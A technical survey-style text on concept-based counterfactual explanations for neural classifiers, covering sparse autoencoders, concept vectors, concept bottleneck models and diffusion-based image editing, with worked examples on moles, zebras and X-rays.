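In an invented example, a layer has two numbers and an SAE has three units, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) as one of the first direction plus one of the second, with a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.41 of the third, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are equally accurate, as is any mixture of them, so the penalty makes the third unit alone the better choice.

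Whether that is the right answer depends on the data. Suppose the first direction represents a dark mole and the second an irregular border. If the two nearly always appear together in the training photographs, training will tend to create a single unit for the combination, because this gives a lower training loss than using two. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A search that uses this unit can't lighten the mole without also smoothing its border, so the doctor would face the confusion described earlier even before anyone generates an image.

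Training an SAE takes no labels but a lot of data, and each of its units must then be named. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 units on 8 billion tokens (pieces of words) for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model.

### How units get names, and how names go wrong

Researchers usually name a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cumbersome manual routine for image models. It also relies on extreme cases. A unit whose top images are all striped shirts may respond weakly to many other things, and a small counterfactual change will often occur in that weaker range.

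Network Dissection automates the comparison for images. It uses photographs in which people have outlined and labelled features such as objects, parts and materials, and gives each unit the label whose outlines best match the areas where the unit is active. The match score is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. Doumanoglou and colleagues used a collection with 1,197 labels and counted a direction as interpretable if its score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. Of 512 directions in ResNet-18, 407 passed, but they shared only 269 different labels, so an explanation that mentions "building" could refer to any of several directions. If a unit responds to something outside the 1,197 labels, it still gets the label that matches best, even though that label is wrong.

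Models trained on images and captions together, such as CLIP, remove the need for the fixed set of outlines. They place images and phrases in a shared space, so software can search for the phrase closest to the images that activate a unit most strongly. The result still depends on the candidate phrases and on the associations between images and words in the captioned data.

For text, a language model can write the description of a unit. Paulo and Belrose tested how well each description separated 100 passages that activate the unit from 100 that don't. Most descriptions were better than guessing but far from exact. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and only a quarter scored above 0.8.

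Some errors are systematic. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on a unit for words starting with the letter L, which can stay off for "lion" because a more specific unit for that word activates instead. The name "starts with L" is then accurate when the unit is on but sometimes wrong when it is off, so a reader who learns that the unit was off might wrongly conclude that the text contained no word starting with L.

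Concept vectors have names from the start, but the name describes the examples and not necessarily what the classifier learned from them. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of "CEOs" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes. The vector seems to represent suits and ties as well as, or instead of, anything about running a company.

Choosing only the units with clear names can also leave out what matters most to a model's predictions. In ResNet-18, Doumanoglou and colleagues found that principal components, the hardest directions to name, had the most consistent influence on the class probabilities. They averaged about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for the researchers' own, more readable directions. The gap was much smaller in three other networks, and in VGG16 it reversed.

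### Detecting a concept and adding it

A counterfactual explanation requires adding or removing a concept, and the direction that best detects it may be the wrong one for that. Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to irregular borders and to dark photographs, and the second only to dark photographs. If α is the irregularity of the border and β the darkness, the activation is

a = α(1, 0) + β(1, 1)

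Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the darkness and leaves α. The detecting direction is therefore (1, −1), and a linear classifier trained on photographs of varying darkness will end up close to it. Raising only the first number makes the border more irregular without changing anything else, so the adding direction is (1, 0). A step along (1, −1) would instead raise α by 2 and lower β by 1, which would also make the photograph lighter.

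This can produce a false explanation. Suppose the score for "malignant" is the second number, so it depends only on darkness and not on the border. The sensitivity along the adding direction is correctly 0. Along the detecting direction it is −1, which wrongly suggests that irregular borders make a mole look less malignant. The classifier-based vector of Kim and colleagues is a detecting direction, so their scores can have this error.

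The simplest way to estimate an adding direction is to subtract the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. This works if the two groups are equally dark on average, but not if the moles with irregular borders are also darker. Doumanoglou and colleagues start from a detecting direction w instead. They compute how much of the concept each image patch contains, z = w · a, and then how the whole activation varies with it:

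s = cov(a, z) / var(z)

They use only patches that contain the concept, because mutually exclusive concepts, such as "car" and "tree", would otherwise distort the estimate. In artificial data with known directions, this made the estimates match the true directions. Their full method learns the detecting and adding directions together, without labels. It also moves activations to a point on the decision boundary of every detector, and favours directions for which the network's prediction is also uncertain there. Each unit in an SAE likewise has an encoder direction for detecting and a decoder direction for adding.

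They demonstrated the difference with pictures of chess pieces. They trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, after printing the word "rook" in the corner of half the rook pictures. When they put the word on every test picture, the network labelled every piece a rook, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 34%. Their method found a detector for the word. Subtracting the adding direction wherever the detector fired raised accuracy on the marked pictures to 65% and lowered it on clean ones by one percentage point. Subtracting the detecting direction by the same rule did not improve accuracy, nor did subtracting nine out of ten random directions.

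Their counterfactual example uses a photograph that ResNet-18 labels "driveway" with a probability of 69%. The researchers edited the activations of the patches containing the road, first removing "road" and then adding "building". In a second edit, they replaced "building" with "airplane".

| Edit to the activations | Top label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | driveway | 69% |
| Remove "road" | driveway | 30.5% |
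| Replace "road" with "building" | outdoor apartment building | 22% |
| Remove "building" | driveway | 70.4% |
| Replace "building" with "airplane" | runway | 57% |

Both replacements changed the label in a sensible way. The intermediate steps are at least as informative, because they show that the driveway label relied heavily on the road and hardly at all on the building. Removing the road more than halved the label's probability but left the label unchanged, so it would be false to say that the label would have been different without the road. The new label in the first replacement also had a probability of only 22%. All of these are activation edits, and the researchers did not check whether a real photograph of the altered scene would get the same labels.

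### Different seeds, different units

An SAE starts from random weights, and the seed that sets them should not affect which concepts it finds. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each unit in one SAE to a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction).

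The SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their units. Those for Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, each had about 131,000 units and shared 30% of them. More training data raised the overlap, but more units lowered it, so the problem may grow with scale. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared units are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, an unrelated concept. Each training run therefore misses some concepts that a person could have understood. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

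SAEs with the sparsity penalty described above were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this type found more than 90% of units in common. Still, two teams could examine the same mole network and find different smallest changes only because one SAE had a unit for a pale halo around the mole and the other didn't. Both explanations could be valid, but a concept's absence from one SAE is poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

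### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis falsely identified brain regions as responding to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects reports of plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These explanations include maps of important pixels, linear classifiers on activations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with apparently interpretable units.

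Its own experiments concern linear classifiers, which are used to find concept vectors. One experiment used the language model BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, a classifier trained on the activations could tell positive from negative reviews much better than chance. The researchers also randomized BERT's weights 100 times and trained classifiers on each version. No layer of the real BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference.

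This happens because much of the information is already in the input. A review that contains "awful" is easy to classify, and random layers can preserve that information. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks. In a third, on the locations of places, the final layers of Pythia 160M did clearly better than the random control, so trained models can pass this test.

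The test itself is simple. Apply the whole method to the trained network and to B random ones, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Kim and colleagues' control varies the random photographs but keeps the network fixed. A vector for stripes might pass that test even in an untrained network, because stripes show up so strongly in the pixels. A different control uses random networks, and twenty of them are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

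Failing the random-network test shows that an accurate detector, or a unit with a clear name, is weak evidence of what the network has learned. The concept could still matter to the output, because a trained network could make heavy use of information that random layers would also have passed on. For a counterfactual explanation, the more important evidence is what happens to the output when the concept changes.

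### Proposed remedies

The easiest response to unstable units is to train several SAEs and keep the units that recur. Paulo and Belrose found that units shared by more seeds tended to have more accurate descriptions. However, keeping only recurring units would discard ones like the unit for court citations. Other methods build stability into training. One earlier team trained two SAEs with different seeds and forced them to align. Archetypal SAE, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for image models, requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of activations from real inputs, which limits how much separate runs can differ. A stable list can still be wrong, though, and neither approach explains what the units mean.

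Ding and colleagues' Concept-SAE gives some units names by reserving them for concepts that the user lists in advance, and leaves the other units free. A model trained on images and text detects whether each listed concept is present in a photograph, and a segmentation model outlines where it is. The reserved units learn to predict each concept's presence and location from the activations. The free units then learn to reconstruct the part of the activations that the reserved units miss, under the usual sparsity penalty.

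All the listed concepts were facial, so the researchers compared how well the reserved units rebuilt the activations for the face and for the background in images of faces. At three layers of ResNet-18, the error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large for the background. With an older method that learned only whether a concept was present, the error was about the same in both areas. The outlines therefore seem to keep background information out of the reserved units. But the accuracy of the names depends on the two models that supplied the labels, and someone still has to name the free units by hand. The paper's stability test uses adversarial images rather than different seeds, so it doesn't address Paulo and Belrose's finding.

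### Choosing a method

Someone explaining the mole network should begin with the words dermatologists already use. If there are photographs with and without an irregular border, a concept vector takes the least work, and it already has a name because the photographs were chosen to show that concept. The next step is to check whether the listed concepts are enough, for instance by using them to predict the network's output on new photographs. If the predictions are poor, the network probably relies on something that isn't on the list.

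Discovery is worth the effort in that case. Factorisation suits a single class with a few hundred images, while a sparse autoencoder makes more sense for text or for a large collection of activations covering many classes. If the search finds a unit that responds to rulers, which doctors sometimes place next to a suspicious mole, the analyst can then collect photographs with and without rulers and compute a concept vector from them, so that the explanation no longer depends on one training run. Peng and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026).

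The analyst should estimate a separate direction for adding the concept, whichever method supplied it, using photographs matched for darkness and anything else likely to be confused with the concept. She should repeat the analysis on at least 20 random networks and, if she used an SAE, with a second seed. She should also move some activations along the adding direction and compare the effect on the output with that of random directions of the same length. If the effect is no larger, she should leave the concept out of the search, even if it has a good name.

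## Searching for the smallest change in concepts

Once the analyst has concept directions that do move the output, she can return to Wachter and colleagues' formula and search over concepts instead of pixels. Let h be the activation that a photograph produces at some layer, g the rest of the network, and v₁, v₂ and so on the concept vectors. The search chooses an amount wᵢ of each concept to add, or to remove if wᵢ is negative, so that this sum is as small as possible:

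L(g(h + Σ wᵢvᵢ), y′) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β Σwᵢ²

with lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every concept

L is small when the network gives the desired output y′. The α term penalises changing many concepts, and the β term penalises large changes to any one of them. The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ keep each concept within its possible range so, for example, the amount of snow in a photograph can't be negative.

### One misread zebra

In an invented example, a network labels a photograph of a zebra "horse". The animal has faint stripes and stands in deep snow, and its "zebra" score is 1.2 below its "horse" score. Relative to the horse score, a unit of stripes raises the zebra score by 0.8, a unit of snow lowers it by 0.6, and a unit of grass raises it by 0.3. These effects are constant if g is linear, as it is in the last layer before the output.

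Raising stripes by 1.5, lowering snow by 2 or raising grass by 4 would each close the gap alone. If concept scores are unbounded, the smallest total change is therefore to raise only stripes, by 1.5. But suppose scores must stay between 0 and 1, and the photograph has 0.2 for stripes and 1.0 for snow. Stripes can then rise by only 0.8, which closes 0.64 of the gap. Snow is the next most effective concept, and lowering it by 0.93, to about 0.07, closes the remaining 0.56.

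Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared changes, gives a third answer. It sets each change in proportion to the concept's effect, wᵢ = 1.2eᵢ / Σeⱼ², where the effects eᵢ are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3.

| Rule | Stripes | Snow | Grass | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total, no bounds | +1.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Smallest total, scores in [0, 1] | +0.80 | −0.93 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Least squares, no bounds | +0.88 | −0.66 | +0.33 | 1.87 |

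Grass appears in the last row only because, when changes are squared, the first small part of any change adds almost nothing to the total. A reader might conclude from that row that the network requires grass to classify an image as a zebra. The row would also put stripes at 1.08, slightly above the maximum possible value.

The bounds matter even more, because they add snow to the explanation, which the first row leaves out. They can also leave the problem without a solution. If the photograph starts with no grass, changing it to full stripes, no snow and full grass raises the zebra score by 1.54 at most. If the gap were 1.6, no change in these three concepts would close it, and the analyst would need a longer list of concepts.

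### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) use this kind of search to explain errors. The desired output is the correct label, and the explanation lists the changes in concepts that would have led the network to it. For everyday photographs, they chose 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They collected 100 images with each concept and 100 without it, and computed the concept vectors at the last layer before the output in ResNet-18. They dropped two concepts whose classifiers scored below 70% on held-out images.

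The distance between an image's activation and a concept classifier's boundary measures how much of the concept the image contains. One unit of the concept is the largest such distance in the data. This makes amounts of different concepts, such as stripes and snow, comparable, but a single extreme photograph can increase the size of a unit. A concept with a larger unit changes the output more for the same penalty.

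The same distances determine the bounds. The search can't add a concept that the classifier already detects, remove one that it doesn't detect, or raise any concept above the largest amount seen. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, moves any wᵢ that has left its range back to the nearest limit, and repeats until w converges. This takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one processor. However, each bound applies to one concept at a time, so adding two concepts with overlapping vectors, such as green and grass, can push both past their limits.

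The method, known as CCE, doesn't quite find the smallest change that flips the label, because its loss L, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, keeps falling after that label has become the most probable. With the penalty weights that Abid and colleagues normally use (α = 0.1 and β = 0.01), two classes and scores limited to [0, 1], the search would raise the zebra's stripes to 1, remove all the snow and add as much grass as it could. The concept weights therefore rank concepts by how much they help. An analyst who wants a minimal explanation should stop as soon as the label flips, or afterwards undo changes one at a time for as long as the new label holds.

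Abid and colleagues tested the ranking on networks in which they had planted faults. They trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal. In each network's training pictures, one animal appeared only with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. They then tested each network on 50 pictures of that animal without the concept. For the pictures it misclassified, they checked whether the planted concept was among the three highest-ranked.

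| Method | Planted concept in top three | Average median rank |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| One concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a network with no planted fault | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

The low score on networks without a planted fault suggests that the method responds to the network and not just to what the pictures lack. The derivative S(x) from the previous section did no better than random choice when applied to single images, though its inventors designed it for whole classes.

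Trying each concept separately worked almost as well as the joint search, as expected when there is only one fault to find. The joint search with bounds should help more when there are several. In another test, the dogs in the training images appeared with either water or a bed. For a misclassified dog standing in water, the one-at-a-time method attributed the error to the absence of both, whereas the joint search with bounds gave water a lower score. Abid and colleagues show this only through selected examples.

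They also applied the method to a skin-disease classifier whose training data for allergic contact dermatitis had 259 images of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified test images of dark skin with this condition, the search ranked "dark skin type" among the top three concepts to remove. In a test on chest X-rays, a classifier trained on frontal views misread 150 side views, and the search attributed every error to the side view. Developers can use both results to decide which images to collect, although neither result is advice for a patient.

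In all these tests, the library contained a suitable concept. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted one, the search returned concepts that resemble it or often occur with it, and a user who didn't know the answer could easily mistake one of these for the cause. The vectors also come from classifiers, so they are directions that detect a concept and can produce the false effects described earlier. The search edits activations rather than images, so the network never processes an actual photograph with more stripes.

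### Concepts defined by text

Collecting 200 images for every concept is slow, and the choice of images affects the explanation. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, drew two random sets of 30 images per concept from the CCE collection. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and CCE's rankings from the two sets agreed very little. Abid and colleagues used more than 30 images per concept, so this test probably overstates the instability of their published results. Another problem is that most pictures of green things show grass, and collecting more pictures of the same kind wouldn't separate the two concepts.

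Their alternative, CounTEX, needs no concept images, because it takes its directions from CLIP's shared space for images and phrases. To get a direction for stripes, it subtracts CLIP's numbers for "a photo of object" from its numbers for the same phrase with "striped" added. The classifier that needs explaining has its own activations, so CounTEX trains two small networks to translate between the two spaces. The search then works as follows:

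1. Translate the photograph's activation into CLIP's space.
2. Add a weighted sum of the text directions.
3. Translate the result back and run the rest of the classifier on it.
4. Adjust the weights, and stop as soon as the label changes.

The translators learn from unlabelled images. Part of their training penalises the round-trip error, which is the difference between an activation and the result of translating it there and back. The penalty matters because a translation error could change the label even if no concepts changed.

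In one example, a classifier labelled a hippopotamus "rhinoceros", and CounTEX's counterfactual explanation added the concept "water" and removed "field". When the researchers used an image editor to replace the background with water, the classifier gave the right label. Editing the image gives better evidence than editing activations, though this classifier was built on CLIP, so CounTEX did not have to translate between the classifier's features and CLIP's.

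CounTEX does not bound its weights and can use lists of up to 1,197 concepts. The version of CLIP used here has a shared space of only 512 dimensions, so a list that long can probably express nearly any change, including an adversarial one, as a mixture of concepts. Only the penalties on w and on the size of the change do much to prevent this. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found related problems on two datasets for judging whether photographs are private. CounTEX altered many concepts at once and gave identical or very similar explanations for a large share of the images. Such explanations may describe the general difference between the two classes more than anything specific to the photograph.

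Another weakness is that specialist terms may be rare in the captions CLIP was trained on. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) applies a similar search to X-ray classifiers, also using directions from a model trained on images and text. A radiologist would want to check that the direction for a term tracks the finding and not just the kind of image the term tends to appear with.

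### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes the search much easier. The analyst doesn't have to estimate any vectors, because she can change a concept's value directly and rerun only the second stage, which predicts the label from the concepts. If that stage is linear, the concepts are yes-or-no, and there are two classes, she can find the fewest changes by hand. She sorts the possible changes by how much they shift the prediction toward the other class, then makes them in order, largest first, until the label flips.

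*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knee X-ray. The model detects a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and predicts grade 2 arthritis. Removing the bone spurs leaves the grade unchanged, while restoring the joint space lowers it to grade 1, so the explanation includes only the narrow joint space.

Searching can be slow when there are many concepts and classes, so one model learns to produce the changed concepts directly. It compresses the image into a short list of numbers z, from which it predicts the concepts and then the label. For a counterfactual, another part of the network takes z, the predicted concepts, the predicted label and the label the user requests, and produces a new list z′. The same two predictors turn z′ into new concepts and a new label. Training rewards correct concepts and labels for the original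 image and the requested label for the counterfactual, and it penalises the distance between z and z′ to keep the change small.

On three datasets, the new concepts led to the requested label 98.5% of the time on average. The best of four search and generation methods, applied to an ordinary bottleneck model, reached 94.3%. The gap was widest on a dataset of 200 bird species with 118 concepts, where the new model reached 99.0% and a method called BayCon reached 66.2%. Methods that search step by step took up to a few hours per bird, while the new model took a few seconds. However, the new model does not guarantee that the change is the smallest, as Dominici and colleagues acknowledge.

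Learning to explain also changed what the model relied on. In one dataset of simple shapes, the researchers made colour a misleading clue to the class. The causal concept effect of colour was 0.17 in an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.02 in theirs, while the effects of shape rose. They consider this an advantage, and it is one for someone building a new classifier. But the doctor with an existing mole network would get an explanation of a different model, which might no longer use the clue she needed to know about.

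### When concept scores carry something else

The standard objection to bottleneck models is *leakage*, which means that a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates information about other concepts from information about the label. The second kind, task leakage, occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

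Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ĉᵢ is the model's score for concept i, Cᵢ indicates whether the concept is actually present, and Y is the label.

Suppose a bottleneck model for moles has a concept for irregular borders but none for rulers, which appear mostly beside malignant moles. Training could produce a first stage that gives a border score of 0.91 when there is a ruler and 0.89 when there isn't, and a second stage with a threshold of 0.90. Both scores are correct for an irregular border. But a search for the smallest change would return "a slightly less irregular border", when the true explanation is "no ruler". Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, but the model would then treat a doubtful border like an obvious one.

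When a model uses enough concepts, their names may hardly matter. If a layer has 512 numbers, 512 random mixtures of them normally preserve all the information, and a linear second stage can recover it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random words worked about as well as real concepts.

A method from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano takes the concepts from an existing network and limits how many each prediction relies on. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, then names each unit based on ten images that activate it and ten that don't. Because a name may be wrong, GPT-4.1 also labels about 1,000 images per concept as having it or not, and a new layer learns to predict those labels. This layer serves as the bottleneck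 instead of the autoencoder's units, and a linear stage with few nonzero weights then predicts the class.

The researchers measure an explanation's length by the number of concepts that supply 95% of the total contribution to a class score, and they set the average length at five. Individual images may need more or fewer concepts, and the remaining 5% can come from any number of them. At this setting, the bottleneck was less accurate than the original network but much more accurate than the other bottleneck models in the comparison.

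| Images | Original network | SAE-based bottleneck | Best other bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday classes) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

One of the skin examples is a concept counterfactual. The model wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist can check the photograph for the nests.

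To measure leakage, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words. Real concepts did better when three to five concepts explained a prediction, but from about ten onwards the two were similar. Even with few concepts, random words gave far better accuracy than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. The limit would not help with the ruler either, because that leak can occur through a single score. The linear stage learns from the true labels, not the original network's outputs, so a change that flips the bottleneck's prediction still has to be tried on the network itself.

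Other papers from 2026 try to reduce leakage in different ways. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the decision as a tree in which each branch point uses only a small set of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty to the training loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which enlarges the bottleneck with unlabelled units to hold the extra information. This may keep that information out of the named concept scores, but a counterfactual could then depend on a unit that nobody can name.

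*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also builds a bottleneck from SAE concepts, and uses language models to discard those that describe the background or other shortcuts. This filtering is sensible for a new classifier, but an explanation of the old one would then omit the ruler when the doctor most needs to know about it.

### Searching without access to activations

A hospital that buys a classifier may be able to see only its outputs. The method in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) needs only those outputs and a collection of images, each with a list of the concepts in it. It measures an edit in steps through a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by relations such as "a cat is a mammal". Replacing a cat with a dog takes two steps, one up to "mammal" and one down to "dog". Replacing it with an ant takes four, because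 the path runs through "animal". Adding or deleting a cat counts as three steps, the distance from "cat" to the most general concept in the graph.

The method measures the edit distance between two images, which is the smallest total weight of edits that turns one image's list of concepts into the other's. It divides this distance by the difference between the model's outputs for the two images to get the length of the link between them. The explanation is the shortest path from the original image to one with the desired label. A link with an edit distance of 4 and an output change of 0.9 has a length of about 4.4, so it is shorter than one with a distance of 2 and a change of 0.3, whose length is about 6.7. The chosen image therefore may not have the fewest edits or the smallest edit distance.

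In their tests with a room classifier, adding a cat changed the label from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office". When they averaged the edits that changed a label to "computer room", they found that the edits added people but never computers. They at first suspected a bug, but most of the images that the classifier labelled "computer room" showed people in laboratory-like rooms without computers.

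Every case on such a path is a real photograph with a known label, so the method avoids both strange activations and doubtful renderings. But it can't control what else differs between photographs. The bedroom with a cat is a different bedroom, with different light and furniture, and anything missing from the lists could have caused the new label. If nobody recorded that one photograph of a mole includes a ruler, it might seem to differ from another only in the mole's border. Good lists are also expensive, especially in medicine, where experts would have to write them.

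*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder directly on time series, such as heart traces or electricity demand, rather than on the model's activations. To test a concept, the method changes its unit, decodes the units into a complete new series, and gives that series to the model as input instead of editing the model's activations.

This works only if decoding doesn't alter the output by itself. Training therefore also penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and the rebuilt series. One further term trains the encoder to recover unfamiliar combinations of units after decoding, and another penalises differences in how the model responds when the same concept changes in different series. On artificial data, the researchers measured how far the output moved when they switched off the units identified as relevant. The score was 2.12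 with every term, 1.91 without the term for similar responses, and 1.31 without the term that preserves the output.

TimeSAE scored highest on three of five real datasets, and another method, CounTS, did on the other two. However, a large change in the model's output when units are removed is only indirect evidence that they were the right units, because removing them may produce a series unlike any the model has seen. Oublal and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals rank concepts in the correct causal order if the approximation error is small enough. Checking that condition requires knowing how the model responds to the exact counterfactual series, which is seldom available outside artificial data. The units also start without names, and matching them to a concept such as "a bad take-off" in recordings of long jumpers again requires labelled examples.

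## Turning a concept change into an edited image

A concept counterfactual for the mole might be "reduce irregular border by 0.4". The doctor can't tell from this which part of the border would be smoother, or whether the colour beside it would change too. Rendering the change gives her an edited photograph that she can compare with the original and run through the same network to check whether the label changes.

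Turning a concept change into pixels requires a second model, a generator, which has its own training data and can't draw some things. The edited image therefore combines what the classifier responds to with what the generator can produce, and the doctor can't see the two separately.

### Adding a concept vector and decoding the result

The simplest renderer is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers, called its code, and rebuilds the image from that code. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used one that others had trained on chest X-rays. They computed a concept vector, as described earlier for stripes, from the codes of 250 X-rays labelled with a finding, such as an enlarged heart, and 250 without it. Adding the enlarged-heart vector to the code of a patient's X-ray and decoding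 the sum gives an X-ray with a larger heart, and subtracting it gives one with a smaller heart.

A vector from a single batch of 500 X-rays was unreliable. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, vectors from different batches of one public dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.27, and vectors from two different datasets had 0.10. Averaging several vectors before comparing them raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.41. Random vectors had a similarity of about 0, so the two datasets seem to share some of the direction, but far less than one would want.

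The researchers then checked whether the changed pixels overlapped the location of the finding, using the overlap measure from Network Dissection. The concept vectors scored 0.36 for enlarged hearts, compared with 0.29 for Latent Shift, an older method that follows a classifier's gradient instead of a concept vector. The concept vectors did worse on the other four findings. They scored 0.04 for atelectasis, compared with 0.10 for Latent Shift, and almost zero for lung nodules, on which Latent Shift also failed.

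Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons. The autoencoder rebuilds small details poorly, and a nodule can be anywhere in the lung while the heart stays in roughly the same place. A sharper decoder would fix only the first problem. One vector can describe enlarging the heart because the change is nearly the same in every patient, but adding a nodule is a different change at each position.

This autoencoder also learned only to reconstruct X-rays, and the vectors came from the labels. The edited image therefore shows what an enlarged heart looks like, not what any particular diagnostic classifier treats as one. Explaining a classifier would require running the edited X-rays through it, which the main experiments did not include.

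StylEx, a method from 2021, trained an image generator together with the classifier, then searched the generator's internal settings for those that changed the classifier's output. Training them together encourages the generator to preserve small details that the classifier uses, even if they hardly affect how the image looks. The settings have no names, so a person still has to look at the images and say what changed. StylEx used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. GAN training is often unstable (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*), and most newer methods use diffusion models instead.

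### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns by removing noise that its developers have added to photographs. After t steps of adding noise, the image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x is the original photograph, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. When ᾱ_t is 0.5, each pixel is 0.71 times its original value plus 0.71 times a random number. The network takes x_t as input and learns to predict ε. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

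To make a counterfactual, one starts from the doctor's photograph and adds only a moderate amount of noise. This hides the details of the border but leaves the position and rough shape of the mole. The model then removes the noise, and at each step a gradient pushes the image towards the other label. If ε̂ is the predicted noise and p(y′ | x_t) is the probability that the classifier gives the desired label, the adjusted prediction is

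ε̃ = ε̂ − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

Removing ε̃ instead of ε̂ moves the image towards pixel values that raise the probability, while the denoiser moves it towards images that look like photographs. The denoiser also tends to erase the faint patterns of an adversarial example, because they resemble the noise it has learned to remove.

The formula needs the classifier's gradient on x_t, which is full of noise, but an ordinary classifier was trained only on clean photographs. On a noisy image it has to extrapolate, so the direction that raises its output may have nothing to do with moles. Developers can train a new classifier on noisy images, but the doctor wanted an explanation of the old one.

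DiME, from 2022, avoids the problem by producing a clean image at every step. It removes all the remaining noise without guidance, runs the ordinary classifier on the result, and uses that gradient to adjust the noisy image. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes around 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual. A much cheaper way is to solve the first equation for x, using the predicted noise:

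x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

The one-step estimate needs only one prediction, but because it removes all the noise at once, it is poor when there is a lot of noise. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on photographs of faces, where the task was to flip a classifier's "smiling" label. Switching DiME to the one-step estimate cut the share of successful flips from 97.2% to 55.2%. Image quality also worsened sharply, with FID, a measure of how far the statistics of edited images differ from those of real ones, rising from 3.17 to 95.76.

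### Keeping the edit in one place

MaskDiME keeps the fast estimate and corrects the damage in two ways. The first is to make the guidance eight times as strong. This flips every label, but the faces have visible artefacts and the FID is still 15.94.

The second is to restrict which pixels may change. At each step, the method computes the classifier's gradient on the estimated clean image and selects the 5% of pixels where it is largest (10% for most tasks other than smiles). The guided denoiser changes only these pixels and a thin margin around them. Everywhere else, the method pastes in the original photograph with the appropriate amount of noise. A second mask, with half as many pixels, limits changes to the clean estimate in the same way.

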